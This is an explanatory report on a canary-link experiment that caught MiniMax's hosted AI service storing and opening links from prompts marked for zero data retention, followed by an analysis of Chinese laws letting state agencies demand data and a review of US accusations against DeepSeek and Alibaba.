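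Between July and October, MiniMax's systems fetched the planted links from more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models. Among requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention, the share was about two-thirds, according to KBY Technologies. The widely repeated figure of nearly two-thirds therefore applies only to requests with a privacy restriction. Their rate may be higher because more of them were routed to MiniMax's own computers, so it doesn't show that MiniMax singled them out.

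The visits usually came two or three days after the prompt. OpenRouter's email gave a range of 40 to 130 hours. Moore told Reuters that the visits came repeatedly from an internet connection in Singapore, and only when a request had gone to MiniMax's cloud. The pattern did not appear when other companies ran MiniMax's models themselves, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Невідомі отримали доступ до конфіденційних даних користувачів китайського AI-стартапу MiniMax* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Reuters report.

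According to OpenRouter's email, links sent to other companies' models through the same providers drew no visits, with one exception. The email also says that the pattern for MiniMax's models was the same whether MiniMax received the request directly from OpenRouter or through another provider. Together with Moore's observation about companies running the models themselves, this is strong evidence that the visits came from MiniMax's hosted service, not from OpenRouter or anything in the downloadable weights.

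Somebody posted one of the links in a chat on Feishu, a workplace app made by ByteDance, 24 days after Dragos had sent it through an American provider. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. The six devices may have belonged to fewer than six people, since many employees have a workplace app on both their computer and their phone. The visits don't show that ByteDance was involved, because other companies also use Feishu for their internal messages.

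The collection of links stopped on 22 October, but Dragos later saw someone try to download private code repositories mentioned in prompts to MiniMax. The researchers don't know who made the attempts or whether any succeeded. They also noticed unusual traffic from the Moscow region connected with the planted links, but could not confirm that anyone there had opened them, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026).

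### MiniMax's explanation

MiniMax said in a notice on 24 November that, to check for threats, its security monitoring had extracted links from some of the requests other companies forwarded to it, stored the links in security logs and automatically opened some of them. It acknowledged that this had happened to requests marked for zero data retention. It said that it had recorded only links and IP addresses, had deleted the links, and had switched off the mechanism on the forwarding routes it had confirmed. In the requests it had checked, it found no sign that prompts or answers had been disclosed to third parties, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), published by the news site anoni.net.

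This explanation fits most of the link visits. MiniMax has data centres in Singapore, where the visits came from, and a checker built into its cloud would not see prompts that other companies processed on their own machines. The checker would also ignore the AWS keys, and nobody used the ones planted in the MiniMax tests. The intruders at the hosting providers, by contrast, tried some of the keys planted there within hours. A thief who had copied whole prompts from MiniMax would probably have tried the keys too, though one who knew about canary keys might have avoided them.

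The delay fits this explanation less well, because a security system meant to catch dangerous links before they do harm needs to check them immediately. MiniMax's system may instead have worked through its logs in batches every few days, which could help the company find customers who were abusing the service. Either way, the delay shows that MiniMax kept the links for days, as it now admits.

MiniMax had earlier given a different account to StreamLake, one of the providers that forwarded requests to it. MiniMax said it had content moderation switched on before 22 October and turned on zero data retention after that. OpenRouter passed this on in its email without vouching for it. Content moderation usually means searching text for forbidden material, while the November notice described a search for security threats. One system could do both, or MiniMax could have been running two. However,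 22 October is the day Dragos saw the link collection stop. MiniMax's account also suggests that, until then, customers could select zero data retention at a router or reseller while MiniMax's own servers weren't applying it.

A person probably posted the link in Feishu, since an automatic link checker does not explain the message there. MiniMax has not commented on it. The most innocent explanation may be that employees were looking into a complaint. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, presumably of its unique part. Someone could have searched the stored links for those characters, found the full address and pasted it into a chat, where colleagues clicked on it. KBY Technologies concludes that whoever shared the link was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. That is possible, but a security log containing complete links would have been enough to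 find the address.

Even if the explanation is innocent, people in Beijing and Shanghai had access to part of a request that a customer had sent through an American company more than three weeks earlier. MiniMax said it found no disclosure to third parties, but that would not rule out access by its own employees. Nobody has confirmed whose devices the six were, but if they belonged to MiniMax's staff, its Singapore data centres did not prevent the material from being read in China.

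The attempts to download code are also unexplained. They came after the link collection had stopped, so they were probably not part of the same automatic process. Somebody may have kept a copy of the repository addresses, or another system may have been working through them. MiniMax did not comment on these attempts either.

MiniMax's finding that whole prompts were not disclosed covers only the requests it examined, and it has not published logs that would let outsiders see how many that was. Deleting the stored links reduced the chance of another leak, but it may also have destroyed evidence about who used them. The notice deals with requests that arrived through other companies, so it is unclear whether the system treated MiniMax's direct API customers the same way.

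The central finding no longer depends on Dragos alone. MiniMax has admitted that it stored and opened links from requests marked as private. Atlas Cloud, an American provider that forwarded requests to MiniMax, said the account was consistent with its own findings. The evidence for the Feishu message, the code downloads and the Moscow traffic comes only from Dragos's records.

### What the router and the providers did

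In its email, OpenRouter told each customer how many requests their account had sent to MiniMax models, which providers had carried them and over what period. It blamed MiniMax and the companies that had forwarded the requests, and denied being the source of the problem. It had asked MiniMax for an explanation but had not received an answer when it sent the email.

OpenRouter then announced broader measures on 22 November. It removed three providers from its service and withdrew zero-data-retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model). OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) explains that the researchers had flagged some of these endpoints and that OpenRouter had added others as a precaution, so the total is not a count of proven breaches. By 1 December the company had not named the three providers it removed,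 so it is unclear whether they are the three in which Dragos found intruders.

OpenRouter is now adapting Dragos's method to run such tests continually. It is also checking network paths for providers that pass requests on to third parties, and a provider must satisfy OpenRouter before an endpoint can regain zero-data-retention status. These checks would probably catch another system that opens links as often as MiniMax's did, but would be less likely to catch one that only stores text.

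Atlas Cloud, Novita and StreamLake all told OpenRouter that they had passed MiniMax requests on to MiniMax. A customer who chose Atlas Cloud because it was American might have assumed that it ran the models itself. Atlas Cloud had used MiniMax's Singapore data centres to avoid processing in China, according to Компьютерное Обозрение. After the findings, it stopped sending requests to MiniMax. It advised anyone who had used MiniMax M3, M2.7 or M3.1 Flash through its platform to treat every secret in those requests as exposed. It also advised them to search their prompts and the models' answers for keys, passwords and private links, and to revoke any they found.

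This was sensible advice even though nobody had used the planted AWS keys. A customer can replace a password in minutes, and has no way to learn whether someone copied it. Revoking a private link may also be simple. But a customer cannot make a supply contract or source code secret again once somebody has read it.

Novita published a privacy notice about its MiniMax requests. StreamLake, owned by the Chinese video company Kuaishou, also warned its customers, according to webindia123's *Chinese AI models raise data security concerns* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Epoch Times. It is unclear whether either company has stopped forwarding requests to MiniMax.

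### What the experiment could not detect

A visit to a canary link reveals an internet address, a time and often the type of device, but not who was using the device or whom they worked for. A Singapore address could belong to MiniMax's own server or to a machine someone else rents there. MiniMax has claimed responsibility for automatic visits, which identifies the source of at least some of them, but the people who opened the link from Feishu remain unknown. The experiment doesn't establish whether a state was involved.

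The experiment also doesn't measure how often people read ordinary prompts. If MiniMax's account is right, a program extracted the links and no person read most of the surrounding text. But Dragos wouldn't detect an employee who read a customer's entire contract without opening a link or trying a password. The share of prompts that people read could be far lower than two-thirds, or it could be higher among prompts that somebody found interesting.

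The bait might also have affected the results. Automated systems may treat a prompt full of keys and unfamiliar links as suspicious and examine it more closely than a request to translate a menu. Coding prompts often contain keys and links, so the experiment probably represents coding use better than casual chat.

The published reports single out MiniMax among the Chinese developers and give no separate results for DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai or Alibaba. The experiment therefore gives little reason to suspect those companies of the same practice or to clear them of it. It is also not known how many of MiniMax's real customers were affected. OpenRouter's emails gave figures for each recipient's account, but no total.

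### Why customers cannot verify zero data retention

Customers cannot confirm zero data retention themselves, because they see only the prompt they send and the answer they receive. Both look the same whether the provider erases the text immediately, keeps it in a log for a month or sends a copy to another company.

A canary test can sometimes prove that a provider broke its promise, but a provider could pass any number of these tests and still be storing every prompt. If MiniMax's system had stored the links without opening them, Dragos would have found no sign of the storage.

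The promise may also have exceptions. According to 송, OpenRouter's documentation makes one for essential safety systems, and a provider might argue that a security log of links qualifies. OpenRouter did not consider the log compatible with the label, since it withdrew the label from the affected endpoints. Customers who had relied on the label learned this only afterward.

Forwarding weakens the promise further, because a setting the customer chooses at the router binds only the company that receives the request and has agreed to that setting. A reseller could delete its own copy immediately, as promised, and still pass the text to a developer that keeps it.

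OpenRouter's customers can name the providers they want, require endpoints with zero-data-retention status, and exclude providers that may store data, which are allowed by default. Switching off training is not enough, because a provider that doesn't train on prompts may still keep them. All of these controls rely on providers having described their practices accurately, which was the weakness Dragos exposed.

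Even a provider that keeps its promise can't protect text from an intruder who copies it on arrival. In *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026), Moore says, "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." At one of the three breached hosting providers, the stolen keys included some from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos took this as a sign that the intruder was copying traffic as it entered the system, in which case deleting the prompts afterwards would not have helped.

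An independent auditor with access to the provider's machines could learn much more than a customer can. The auditor could read the software that handles prompts, search the disks and backups for test phrases, and check which employees have permission to open the logs. Such an audit would have been a good way to find MiniMax's link store. But an audit covers only the systems that the provider discloses, as they are at the time of the visit, and a later software update can change what those systems keep.

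Some providers also let customers check which software handles their prompts. They run the model in a protected area of the processor, which issues a signed statement identifying the software inside it. The customer can compare this with the software the provider has published or an auditor has approved. This method, called confidential computing, makes it harder for the operator to secretly read or store prompts. It protects a prompt only if the text stays encrypted until it reaches the protected area, so a router that must read the request on the way can still keep a copy.

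## What can the Chinese government demand from an AI company?

An AI company may have to hand over users' prompts if a government orders it to, even if it keeps every promise in its privacy policy. In China, such an order would most likely come from the police, under the Ministry of Public Security, or from the state security organs, under the Ministry of State Security, which handle foreign intelligence and counter-espionage. Several laws require companies to help these agencies. The best known abroad is the National Intelligence Law of 2017, but the Data Security Law of 2021 and the Counter-Espionage Law, which the legislature revised in 2023, deal more directly with data. The Cybersecurity Law also requires companies to provide technical support. Regulators have issued rules on generative AI and software flaws as well, though mostly for purposes other than helping the police and state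 security.

| Provision | Who may ask | Purpose | Approval | If the company refuses | Telling the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law, Articles 7 and 14 | State security; police and military intelligence | Intelligence work | None specified for a request for help | Up to 15 days' detention for "obstruction" | Not if it reveals intelligence secrets |
| Counter-Espionage Law, Article 26 | State security | Counter-espionage | Head of a state security office at city level or above | Fine under the Data Security Law | Not if it reveals state secrets |
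| Data Security Law, Article 35 | Police and state security | National security or a criminal investigation | "Strict", but by unnamed officials | Fine of up to 500,000 yuan | Not addressed |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 30 | Police and state security | National security or a criminal investigation | None specified | Order to comply, then a fine of up to 500,000 yuan | Not addressed |
| Generative-AI measures, Article 19 | The internet regulator and other ministries | Supervising AI services offered in China | None specified | Warning, order to comply, suspension of the service | Not addressed |
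| Software-flaw rules, Article 7 | The industry ministry, without having to ask | Getting flaws fixed | None needed | Fine under the Cybersecurity Law | Must warn users who need to install a fix |

None of these provisions requires a judge's approval. Where the text names an approving official, that person works for the agency making the demand.

### Orders for stored data

Article 35 of the Data Security Law lets the police and state security collect data when they need it to protect national security or investigate a crime. Whoever holds the data must cooperate. The article leaves the approval procedure to other rules. Under Article 48, a company that refuses faces an order to comply, a warning and a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $74,000), and the managers responsible face personal fines of up to 100,000 yuan. Fines of this size would matter little to a company as large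 as Alibaba. Companies probably feel more pressure from their dependence on the state for licences and from what could happen to their managers.

The Counter-Espionage Law gives state security a similar power. Under Article 26, officers can inspect and take documents, data and other material with approval from the head of a city-level office, but may not take more than the task needs. Article 32 requires people and organisations to answer truthfully when state security investigates espionage, and they may not refuse. China Justice Observer (2020) describes the same rule in its summary of the 2014 law, so the duty predates the 2023 revision.

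The revision also widened the definition of espionage. The older law protected state secrets and intelligence, while the new one adds any other document, data or object that bears on "national security interests". The law leaves that phrase undefined, as the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center pointed out in a bulletin for American businesses (NCSC (2023)). The wider definition means more investigations in which state security can demand data.

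### The duty of technical support

Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law requires "network operators" to give the police and state security agencies technical support and assistance when those agencies are protecting national security or investigating crimes. The term covers anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one, according to a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). DeepSeek and Moonshot both fit that definition. Older commentary calls the provision Article 28, its number before amendments took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) found that the amendments left operators' duties unchanged.

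The law does not define technical support. The term could cover explaining how a database works, decrypting a file, or setting up a system that copies one user's prompts as they arrive, even at a service that normally stores none. Covert surveillance falls under other provisions. Article 15 of the National Intelligence Law and Article 37 of the Counter-Espionage Law both require "strict" approval before officers use technical surveillance, so Article 30 is perhaps better read as a duty to help with surveillance that another law authorises.

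If a company withholds support, the authorities first order it to correct this. If it still refuses, or if the case is serious, they fine it 50,000 to 500,000 yuan and fine the staff responsible 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. CSET's translation contains no penalty for refusing because it leaves out the real Article 70 and misnumbers most of the articles after it. The article appears in the Japanese version in *国家安全保障に係る主要な法制度* (2026), published by Japan's trade-promotion agency, JETRO. A machine translation hosted by the American health institute NIAID contains the same offence.

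Article 23 requires operators to keep network logs for at least six months. The article covers records of how the network runs and of security incidents, so a list of connections and times, without any prompts, would seem to satisfy it. A company that kept a promise to delete all prompts could therefore still tell the police which accounts connected, when, and from where.

Article 49 also requires operators to act without a request. When they discover that a user has published or sent prohibited information, they must stop it from spreading, keep a record and report it. The drafters had social media in mind, and it is unclear whether a private question to a chatbot counts as information that a user has published.

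Under Article 2, the Cybersecurity Law applies to networks within mainland China, and CSET's translators note that the Chinese term excludes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. The Library of Congress' *China* (2026) and Greenberg Traurig describe different things when the first reports that the amendments expanded the law's effect abroad and the second states that its jurisdiction has not changed. The expanded article lets the authorities pursue people and organisations abroad who endanger China's own cybersecurity, for instance by freezing their assets. It does not require a company in Singapore to give the Chinese police technical support.

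### What the National Intelligence Law adds

The main duty is in Article 7 of the National People's Congress's *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic* (2017), which requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "according to law", and to keep any intelligence secrets they learn. Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of individuals and organisations. Article 10 lets intelligence bodies use the means they need inside China and abroad, and Article 14 lets them require help from any organisation or citizen.

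Article 14 of China's National Intelligence Law, which lets intelligence agencies request help, does not say that these requests need approval. Article 16 does require officers to get approval and show identification before they enter restricted places, question people or examine files. The law sets no fine for failing to help, but Article 28 punishes obstructing intelligence work with a warning or up to 15 days' detention, or with prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime.

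Chinese intelligence officers probably asked companies for help before 2017. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, published by the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, calls China's 2017 intelligence law the first official authorisation of intelligence in the People's Republic and treats it as putting existing practice into writing.

### Foreigners' data and secrecy

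Chinese law treats a foreigner's chats much like anyone else's once they are on a server in China. The State Council's *网络数据安全管理条例* (2024), regulations on network data in force since January 2025, apply to all processing of network data within mainland China, and the article on their scope makes no exception for data about foreigners. Under rules the internet regulator issued in March 2024, a company that brings personal data into China, processes them and sends them out again can skip the usual export checks, provided it adds no Chinese personal data or "important data" during processing. This exemption makes it easier for a company in Hangzhou to serve users in Germany, but it does not limit what the police can demand while the data are in China.

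The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, also covers anyone whose data a company handles in China. On paper, it protects a German user against Chinese officials as well as the company. Article 34 limits state bodies to handling the data their legal duties require. Under Article 35, they must notify the person unless another law requires secrecy or notification would hinder their work. A state security investigation would nearly always fall under one of those exceptions. If officials break the rules, Article 68 makes their superiors or the privacy regulator responsible for correcting them.

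The company will probably also keep quiet about any request. Both the intelligence law and the Counter-Espionage Law oblige it to protect official secrets, and officials decide what is secret. The Swedish National China Centre's brief on the intelligence law (NKK (2025)) describes a newer category, "work secrets", for information that falls short of a state secret but could cause harm if leaked. A company unsure whether it may mention a request has good reason to say nothing. Z.ai promises to tell API customers about binding requests, but only where the law allows it, so foreign customers would probably not be told about the requests that worry them most.

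Foreign authorities face much stricter rules than Chinese ones. Article 36 of the Data Security Law and Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law forbid companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without the Chinese government's approval. These rules resemble blocking statutes in other countries and protect users against some foreign demands. Under them, a German court investigating what DeepSeek had given to Chinese state security might also need the Chinese government's permission to see the records.

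### AI rules and software flaws

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public within mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. A chatbot available only abroad therefore falls outside the measures even if its developer is in Shanghai, but the developer is still subject to the Data Security Law and the Counter-Espionage Law.

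DeepSeek and Moonshot also serve Chinese users, so the measures cover at least that part of their business. Article 19 requires a provider under inspection to explain the source, size and type of its training data, and to give regulators the technical and data support they need. A company that trained a domestic model on foreign users' chats might have to disclose this. But the power is meant for supervising the model and would be an odd basis for demanding one user's conversations, especially when the security agencies have more direct powers. Article 11, by contrast, forbids providers to unlawfully keep or share identifiable prompts.

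The 2026 amendments to the Cybersecurity Law also added an article on AI. In CSET's translation, Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision. It gives the police and state security no new power to demand data.

Rules dating from September 2021 require the maker of a software or hardware product to report a newly discovered flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The ministry shares the reports with a national emergency-response team and a centre run by the police. The maker must also fix the flaw, and may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the maker of the affected product.

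The rules' stated purpose is to get flaws repaired, and prompt reporting does help with that. The worry for foreign users is the time before the repair. If Moonshot found a flaw in its browser extension that let outsiders read users' text, Chinese officials could know of it before the users did. Someone with access to the report could use the flaw to steal data without asking Moonshot for anything. The rules do not authorise this, and reporting a flaw does not itself hand over any prompts.

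### Three readings of the National Intelligence Law

Much of the foreign debate is about whether Article 7 of the intelligence law makes every Chinese company a potential arm of the intelligence services. Murray Scot Tanner, an American analyst of Chinese policing, gives the broadest reading of the text in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017). He argues that earlier security laws mainly required people to help stop foreign spies, while the intelligence law requires them to help China's own services collect intelligence.

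Tanner's case rests largely on what the law leaves out. It does not define "intelligence" or "intelligence work", and it ties both to a concept of national security that includes the economy, technology and culture. It does not expressly let anyone refuse a request, and it punishes obstruction without explaining how that differs from failing to help. A company can complain about an abuse of power, perhaps only to the agency that committed it, but the law provides no way to suspend an improper demand while the complaint is pending. American companies have challenged secret demands in federal court. Tanner also compared the final law with a draft from May 2017 and found that legislators had removed "enterprises" from the list of those who must help. The change does little to protect companies, because the list still includes organisations and citizens, which covers companies and their employees.

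Jeremy Daum, who founded the translation site China Law Translate, reads the same articles more narrowly. In a 2024 essay, he doubted that legislators meant Article 7 to make people gather or share information. The article has no enforcement mechanism of its own, and the phrase "according to law" makes it subject to the limits in other statutes, such as the Personal Information Protection Law. Daum thinks the best guide to what "intelligence work" means is Article 11, which describes the information that the services should collect. According to China Justice Observer, the services collect information about harmful acts that foreign organisations or individuals carry out, instigate or fund, or that people in China commit with them, to prevent, stop or punish those acts. Gu Bin, a scholar at Beijing Foreign Studies University, has likewise argued that the law permits only defensive intelligence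 work.

Daum is probably right that Article 7 is a weak basis for claiming that Chinese companies must spy on their own initiative. His argument about enforcement is less reassuring for users of a hosted chatbot, because the Data Security Law and the Cybersecurity Law both include fines for refusing to cooperate. Daum also accepts that a company would find it hard to resist a direct request from the security services, and that the law as he reads it doesn't stop China from spying.

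The third reading came out of a dispute about Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. In 2018, Huawei gave American regulators a 37-page opinion from Zhong Lun, a Beijing law firm, which concluded that the intelligence law did not reach Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China. The London firm Clifford Chance reviewed the opinion and generally agreed with it, according to Wccftech's *US Legal Expert*. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* questions both documents, reporting that the review carried a disclaimer that no one should treat it as a legal opinion on Chinese law, and that Zhong Lun's managing partner is also a Communist Party official within the firm. These are reasons for caution, but they don't show that Zhong Lun misread the law.

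Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, published a critique of Zhong Lun's opinion in March 2019. He argues that the exact wording of the law matters little, because a company that refused a demand would have no independent court to back it. Chinese courts operate under Communist Party leadership, and a judge would have to rule against the security services on a matter they had labelled national security. Other specialists disagree, including Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania, who submitted a statement that largely supported Huawei's position. Clarke acknowledges this in comments reproduced in the blog post *Huawei*.

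If Clarke is right, it is puzzling that Beijing writes such laws at all. *Signaling Through National Security Lawmaking* (2025), an article based on interviews, argues that China could restrict exports or sanction foreign companies without any formal statute, and passes laws partly to send signals. The article concerns trade and investment, so it is only indirect evidence about demands for data. But it helps explain how China could have detailed laws that do little to limit what officials can do.

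Clarke's argument is the most persuasive for a company in China facing a specific, serious request. It would be weaker if Chinese courts were known to uphold refusals. In less extreme cases, the law's wording still matters because a company's lawyers can use it to narrow an excessive request or insist on the required signature, and a local official with a weak case may prefer to drop the matter.

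Beijing denies that it makes companies break foreign law. According to the Financial Times, Zhang Yesui, the vice-minister of foreign affairs, accepted in March 2019 that organisations and citizens must assist intelligence work, but said that "China asks companies to strictly abide by local laws" when they operate abroad. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson has also said that Chinese institutions do not require backdoors (hidden ways into equipment).

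Neither statement helps someone who uses a chatbot hosted in Hangzhou. The local law there is Chinese law, and the operator doesn't need a backdoor because it already receives the user's text. Zhang's assurance would mean more for a subsidiary in Singapore, since it implies that Singapore's law comes first. But it is a diplomatic statement, and a company could not rely on it in court.

### Europe's study of government access

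In 2020, the European Union's highest court ruled in *Schrems II* that companies sending personal data abroad must check whether the destination country's law undermines the protection they promise. Under European law, the test is whether government access follows clear rules, is limited to what is necessary, has independent oversight and leaves the person affected with a remedy. The European Data Protection Board then commissioned outside researchers to examine law and practice in China, India and Russia, and published their *Legal study on government access to data in third countries* in November 2021.

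Eva Jarbekk and Sondre Arora Aaserud reviewed the study for a Norwegian law firm and found its results unsurprising. Their review, *Is it safe to transfer personal data to China, India, or Russia?*, concludes that the study creates difficulties for companies that want to send data to any of the three countries, but that it is useful for assessing a particular transfer. Chinese law does badly on the European criteria even without Clarke's argument about the courts. Approvals come from within the agencies, the exceptions to notification cover most security cases, and complaints go to officials. The study predates the 2023 Counter-Espionage Law, which widened state security's powers. Ireland's privacy regulator pointed to the same family of laws in its 2025 decision against TikTok.

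Companies that export data have to make this assessment, but DeepSeek may not count as an exporter because, as Christakis argues, European users give it their data directly. He still faults DeepSeek for saying nothing about possible access by Chinese authorities under national security laws.

### A German user's chats, in Hangzhou and in Singapore

Suppose a woman in Leipzig uses a chatbot run by a company in Hangzhou to draft letters for a Uyghur exile group. Hangzhou's state security office suspects the group of working with people in Xinjiang against the Chinese state, and wants her chats.

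The office can use Article 26 of the Counter-Espionage Law. An officer writes a request that identifies her account, perhaps by an email address found on someone else's phone. Once the head of the office approves the request, officers take it to the company and show their identification. No German authority has a say, because her text went directly from her laptop to a server in China. The company's lawyers can check the approval and ask the officers to leave out chats unrelated to the group. If the company refuses outright, it faces a fine, and its managers may fear being accused of obstruction.

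The company hands over the data it holds on a user. If it keeps chats for as long as an account exists, as DeepSeek does, that could include years of conversations, along with IP addresses and device details. State security does not notify the user, since that would hinder the investigation, and the company has to protect official secrets. A user covered by the GDPR has the right to ask the company what data it has shared about them, but could not tell whether the answer was complete.

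This case fits even Daum's narrow reading, because the office is investigating what it regards as a foreign-linked threat. The readings differ if the woman designs machine tools and an official wants her drawings for a Chinese competitor. The Counter-Espionage Law would not naturally apply, and the Data Security Law would require a crime or a threat to national security. The intelligence law might still cover the request on Tanner's reading, since it links intelligence to economic interests, but probably not on Daum's. Clarke would doubt that the company could safely refuse in either case.

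Suppose the company moves all its foreign users' chats to a subsidiary in Singapore. Chinese officers have no authority to serve an order there. The police could ask Singapore's government for legal assistance, but Singapore would apply its own law, which allows it to refuse in political cases. Asking would also be slow and would reveal the investigation to another government.

It would be quicker for the Chinese government to go to the parent company in Hangzhou. If engineers there can log in to the Singapore database, they can copy the chats from China. Although the data are stored abroad, the people who must cooperate and the computers they use are in China. Article 35 of the Data Security Law contains no exception for data that a company stores elsewhere but can access. If the engineers have this access, the move to Singapore has hardly changed anything for the woman in Leipzig.

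The move helps more if only the subsidiary's staff can open the database. The parent would then have to tell them to send the chats, and they would have grounds to refuse. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act restricts sending personal data out of the country, and Zhong Lun's opinion suggests that the Chinese intelligence law doesn't bind the subsidiary's staff. However, the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling concluded in 2019 that the law applies to all Chinese citizens and could reach the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, though it relied on an English translation and did not interpret the law as a Chinese court would.

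The outcome might depend on the staff. A parent company can replace a subsidiary's directors. Tanner expected that officials might approach employees as individual citizens instead of going through their employer, and an engineer in Singapore with a Chinese passport and parents in Hangzhou may feel unable to refuse. If the subsidiary stores no prompts, the engineer has no old letters to send. State security would need someone to change the software to record the woman's future chats, and colleagues in Singapore might notice the change.

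## Is there evidence that the Chinese government has obtained foreign users' data?

No public record appears to show Chinese officials obtaining a foreign user's prompts from an AI company. American officials and legislators have accused DeepSeek and Alibaba of giving user data to the Chinese state, and some of these accusations have better support than others. Alibaba denies the accusation, and DeepSeek did not answer when Reuters asked about its privacy practices.

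A legal power means that the state could order a company to hand over data. A technical path means that the data go to computers or employees within the state's reach. An assertion is a claim that the state did receive data, and it is more credible if the person making it is named and explains how they know. A documented instance would be evidence that outsiders can check, such as an order, an access log or a court file, showing that a particular agency obtained particular data. Chinese law lets the state order any developer based in China to hand over data, so an accusation is informative only if it shows more than the existence of that power.

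### The House report on DeepSeek

On 16 April 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by its Republican chairman, Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi. The committee said in its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), that DeepSeek "covertly funnels American user data to the Chinese Communist Party".

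The report documents a technical path for user data to reach China. Its evidence consists of DeepSeek's privacy policy, the China Mobile code in the web login, the app's weak encryption, and tracking tools from ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent. "Covertly" is an odd word for storage in China, which DeepSeek discloses in its policy. The committee emphasized China Mobile, which is under limited US sanctions over its alleged ties to the Chinese military, according to Fortune (2025). But the committee acknowledged that nobody had confirmed how much data passed through DeepSeek's links to China Mobile.

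To argue that data on servers in China reaches the Communist Party, the committee relied on Chinese laws that compel companies to share data. These laws show that the party could obtain Americans' chats, a weaker claim than the one in the press release. The committee had unpublished material on other subjects, including a letter from OpenAI about DeepSeek copying its models, but it cited only published sources on user data. In *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*, Huot-Marchand (2025) summarised the report as claiming that DeepSeek is a Chinese espionage tool, but the evidence supports only the claim that Chinese intelligence could use the service.

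In February 2025, when several governments were restricting DeepSeek, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China had never required companies or individuals to collect or store data illegally, and never would. The statement does not cover foreign users' main worry, which is that the government could lawfully order DeepSeek to hand over data the company has already collected.

### An unnamed official's claim about DeepSeek

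In June 2025, a senior US State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek was sharing user information and statistics with Beijing's surveillance apparatus. The official also said that DeepSeek had "willingly" supported China's military and intelligence operations (Taipei Times, 2025). If so, the Chinese government may not have needed to use its legal powers to get the data.

This is a direct assertion that the state has received data, and a senior official may have seen intelligence that legislators working from published sources had not. But the official insisted on anonymity and offered no verifiable example. "User information and statistics" could mean anything from complete conversations to a monthly count of accounts. The official also did not say whether the information concerned foreigners, and DeepSeek has many users in China.

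As evidence for the broader charge of military links, the official cited procurement records in which the Chinese army and defence industry mention DeepSeek more than 150 times. Reuters could not verify the records. Even if they are accurate, they show only that the army was buying or using DeepSeek's technology, which it could do without receiving other customers' data. China's foreign and commerce ministries did not respond to Reuters.

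### The White House memo on Alibaba

In November 2025, the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba of helping the Chinese military with operations against American targets. The memo claimed that Alibaba gives the Chinese authorities and military customer data, including "IP addresses, WiFi information and payment records", according to *Alibaba denies report it helps China's military target US* (2025), a story from the news agency AFP published by SpaceDaily.

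The Standard's *White House says Alibaba is helping Chinese military target US, FT reports* noted that the memo includes declassified top-secret intelligence. This may make it the strongest of the three American accusations, but the public knows it only through press accounts, and the Financial Times could not verify its claims. Bloomberg's *White House Memo Claims Alibaba Has China Military Ties, FT Says* (2025) reported that the memo gave no details of what the Chinese military was targeting in the United States.

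The reported data are the kind an online shop or cloud company would hold about its customers. The press accounts do not mention prompts to Qwen or specify which customers' data Alibaba allegedly handed over. If the memo is right, businesses using Qwen would have good reason to doubt Alibaba's promises, but the memo would not show that anyone had obtained their prompts.

Alibaba called the claims "completely false" and blamed someone trying to undermine President Trump's recent trade deal with China. Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for China's embassy in Washington, said Beijing would never require companies to provide "data located in foreign countries in violation of local laws". His statement, like Zhang Yesui's assurance in 2019, does not cover chats stored in China.

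Moolenaar treated the story as confirmation. In *Moolenaar* (2025), a statement from the Select Committee, he said that "Alibaba has no choice but to give up sensitive data on its customers", and that it would otherwise suffer as its founder, Jack Ma, had. His argument rests on legal power and political pressure, and would be just as persuasive without the memo. Ma's example is also imperfect, because his troubles began in 2020 after he criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. They show that the state can punish a famous businessman, but not what happens to a company that refuses to hand over data.

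### China's investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published a report on seven Chinese companies' use of its Claude models, alleging that DeepSeek and Moonshot had been sending sensitive user data to Claude. China's internet regulator then opened an investigation into data leaving China, according to people cited in the technology news article *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*.

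According to the Israeli news site ynet (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 35 million exchanges with Claude to the two companies, which it said were trying to improve their own models. Some of the exchanges contained real users' questions, which the companies had allegedly passed on without telling the users. A person who typed a question into Kimi may therefore have received an answer that came at least partly from Claude, an American model. Anthropic competes with both companies and wants to stop them copying its models, but it has direct evidence of what its own servers received.

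The regulator sent staff to both companies' offices and questioned executives and employees to find out how serious the leak was, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency. Chinese officials feared that military, police and company data had been exposed to the United States. Stan (2026) reported in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that Alibaba had run a larger campaign but was not the focus of the investigation.

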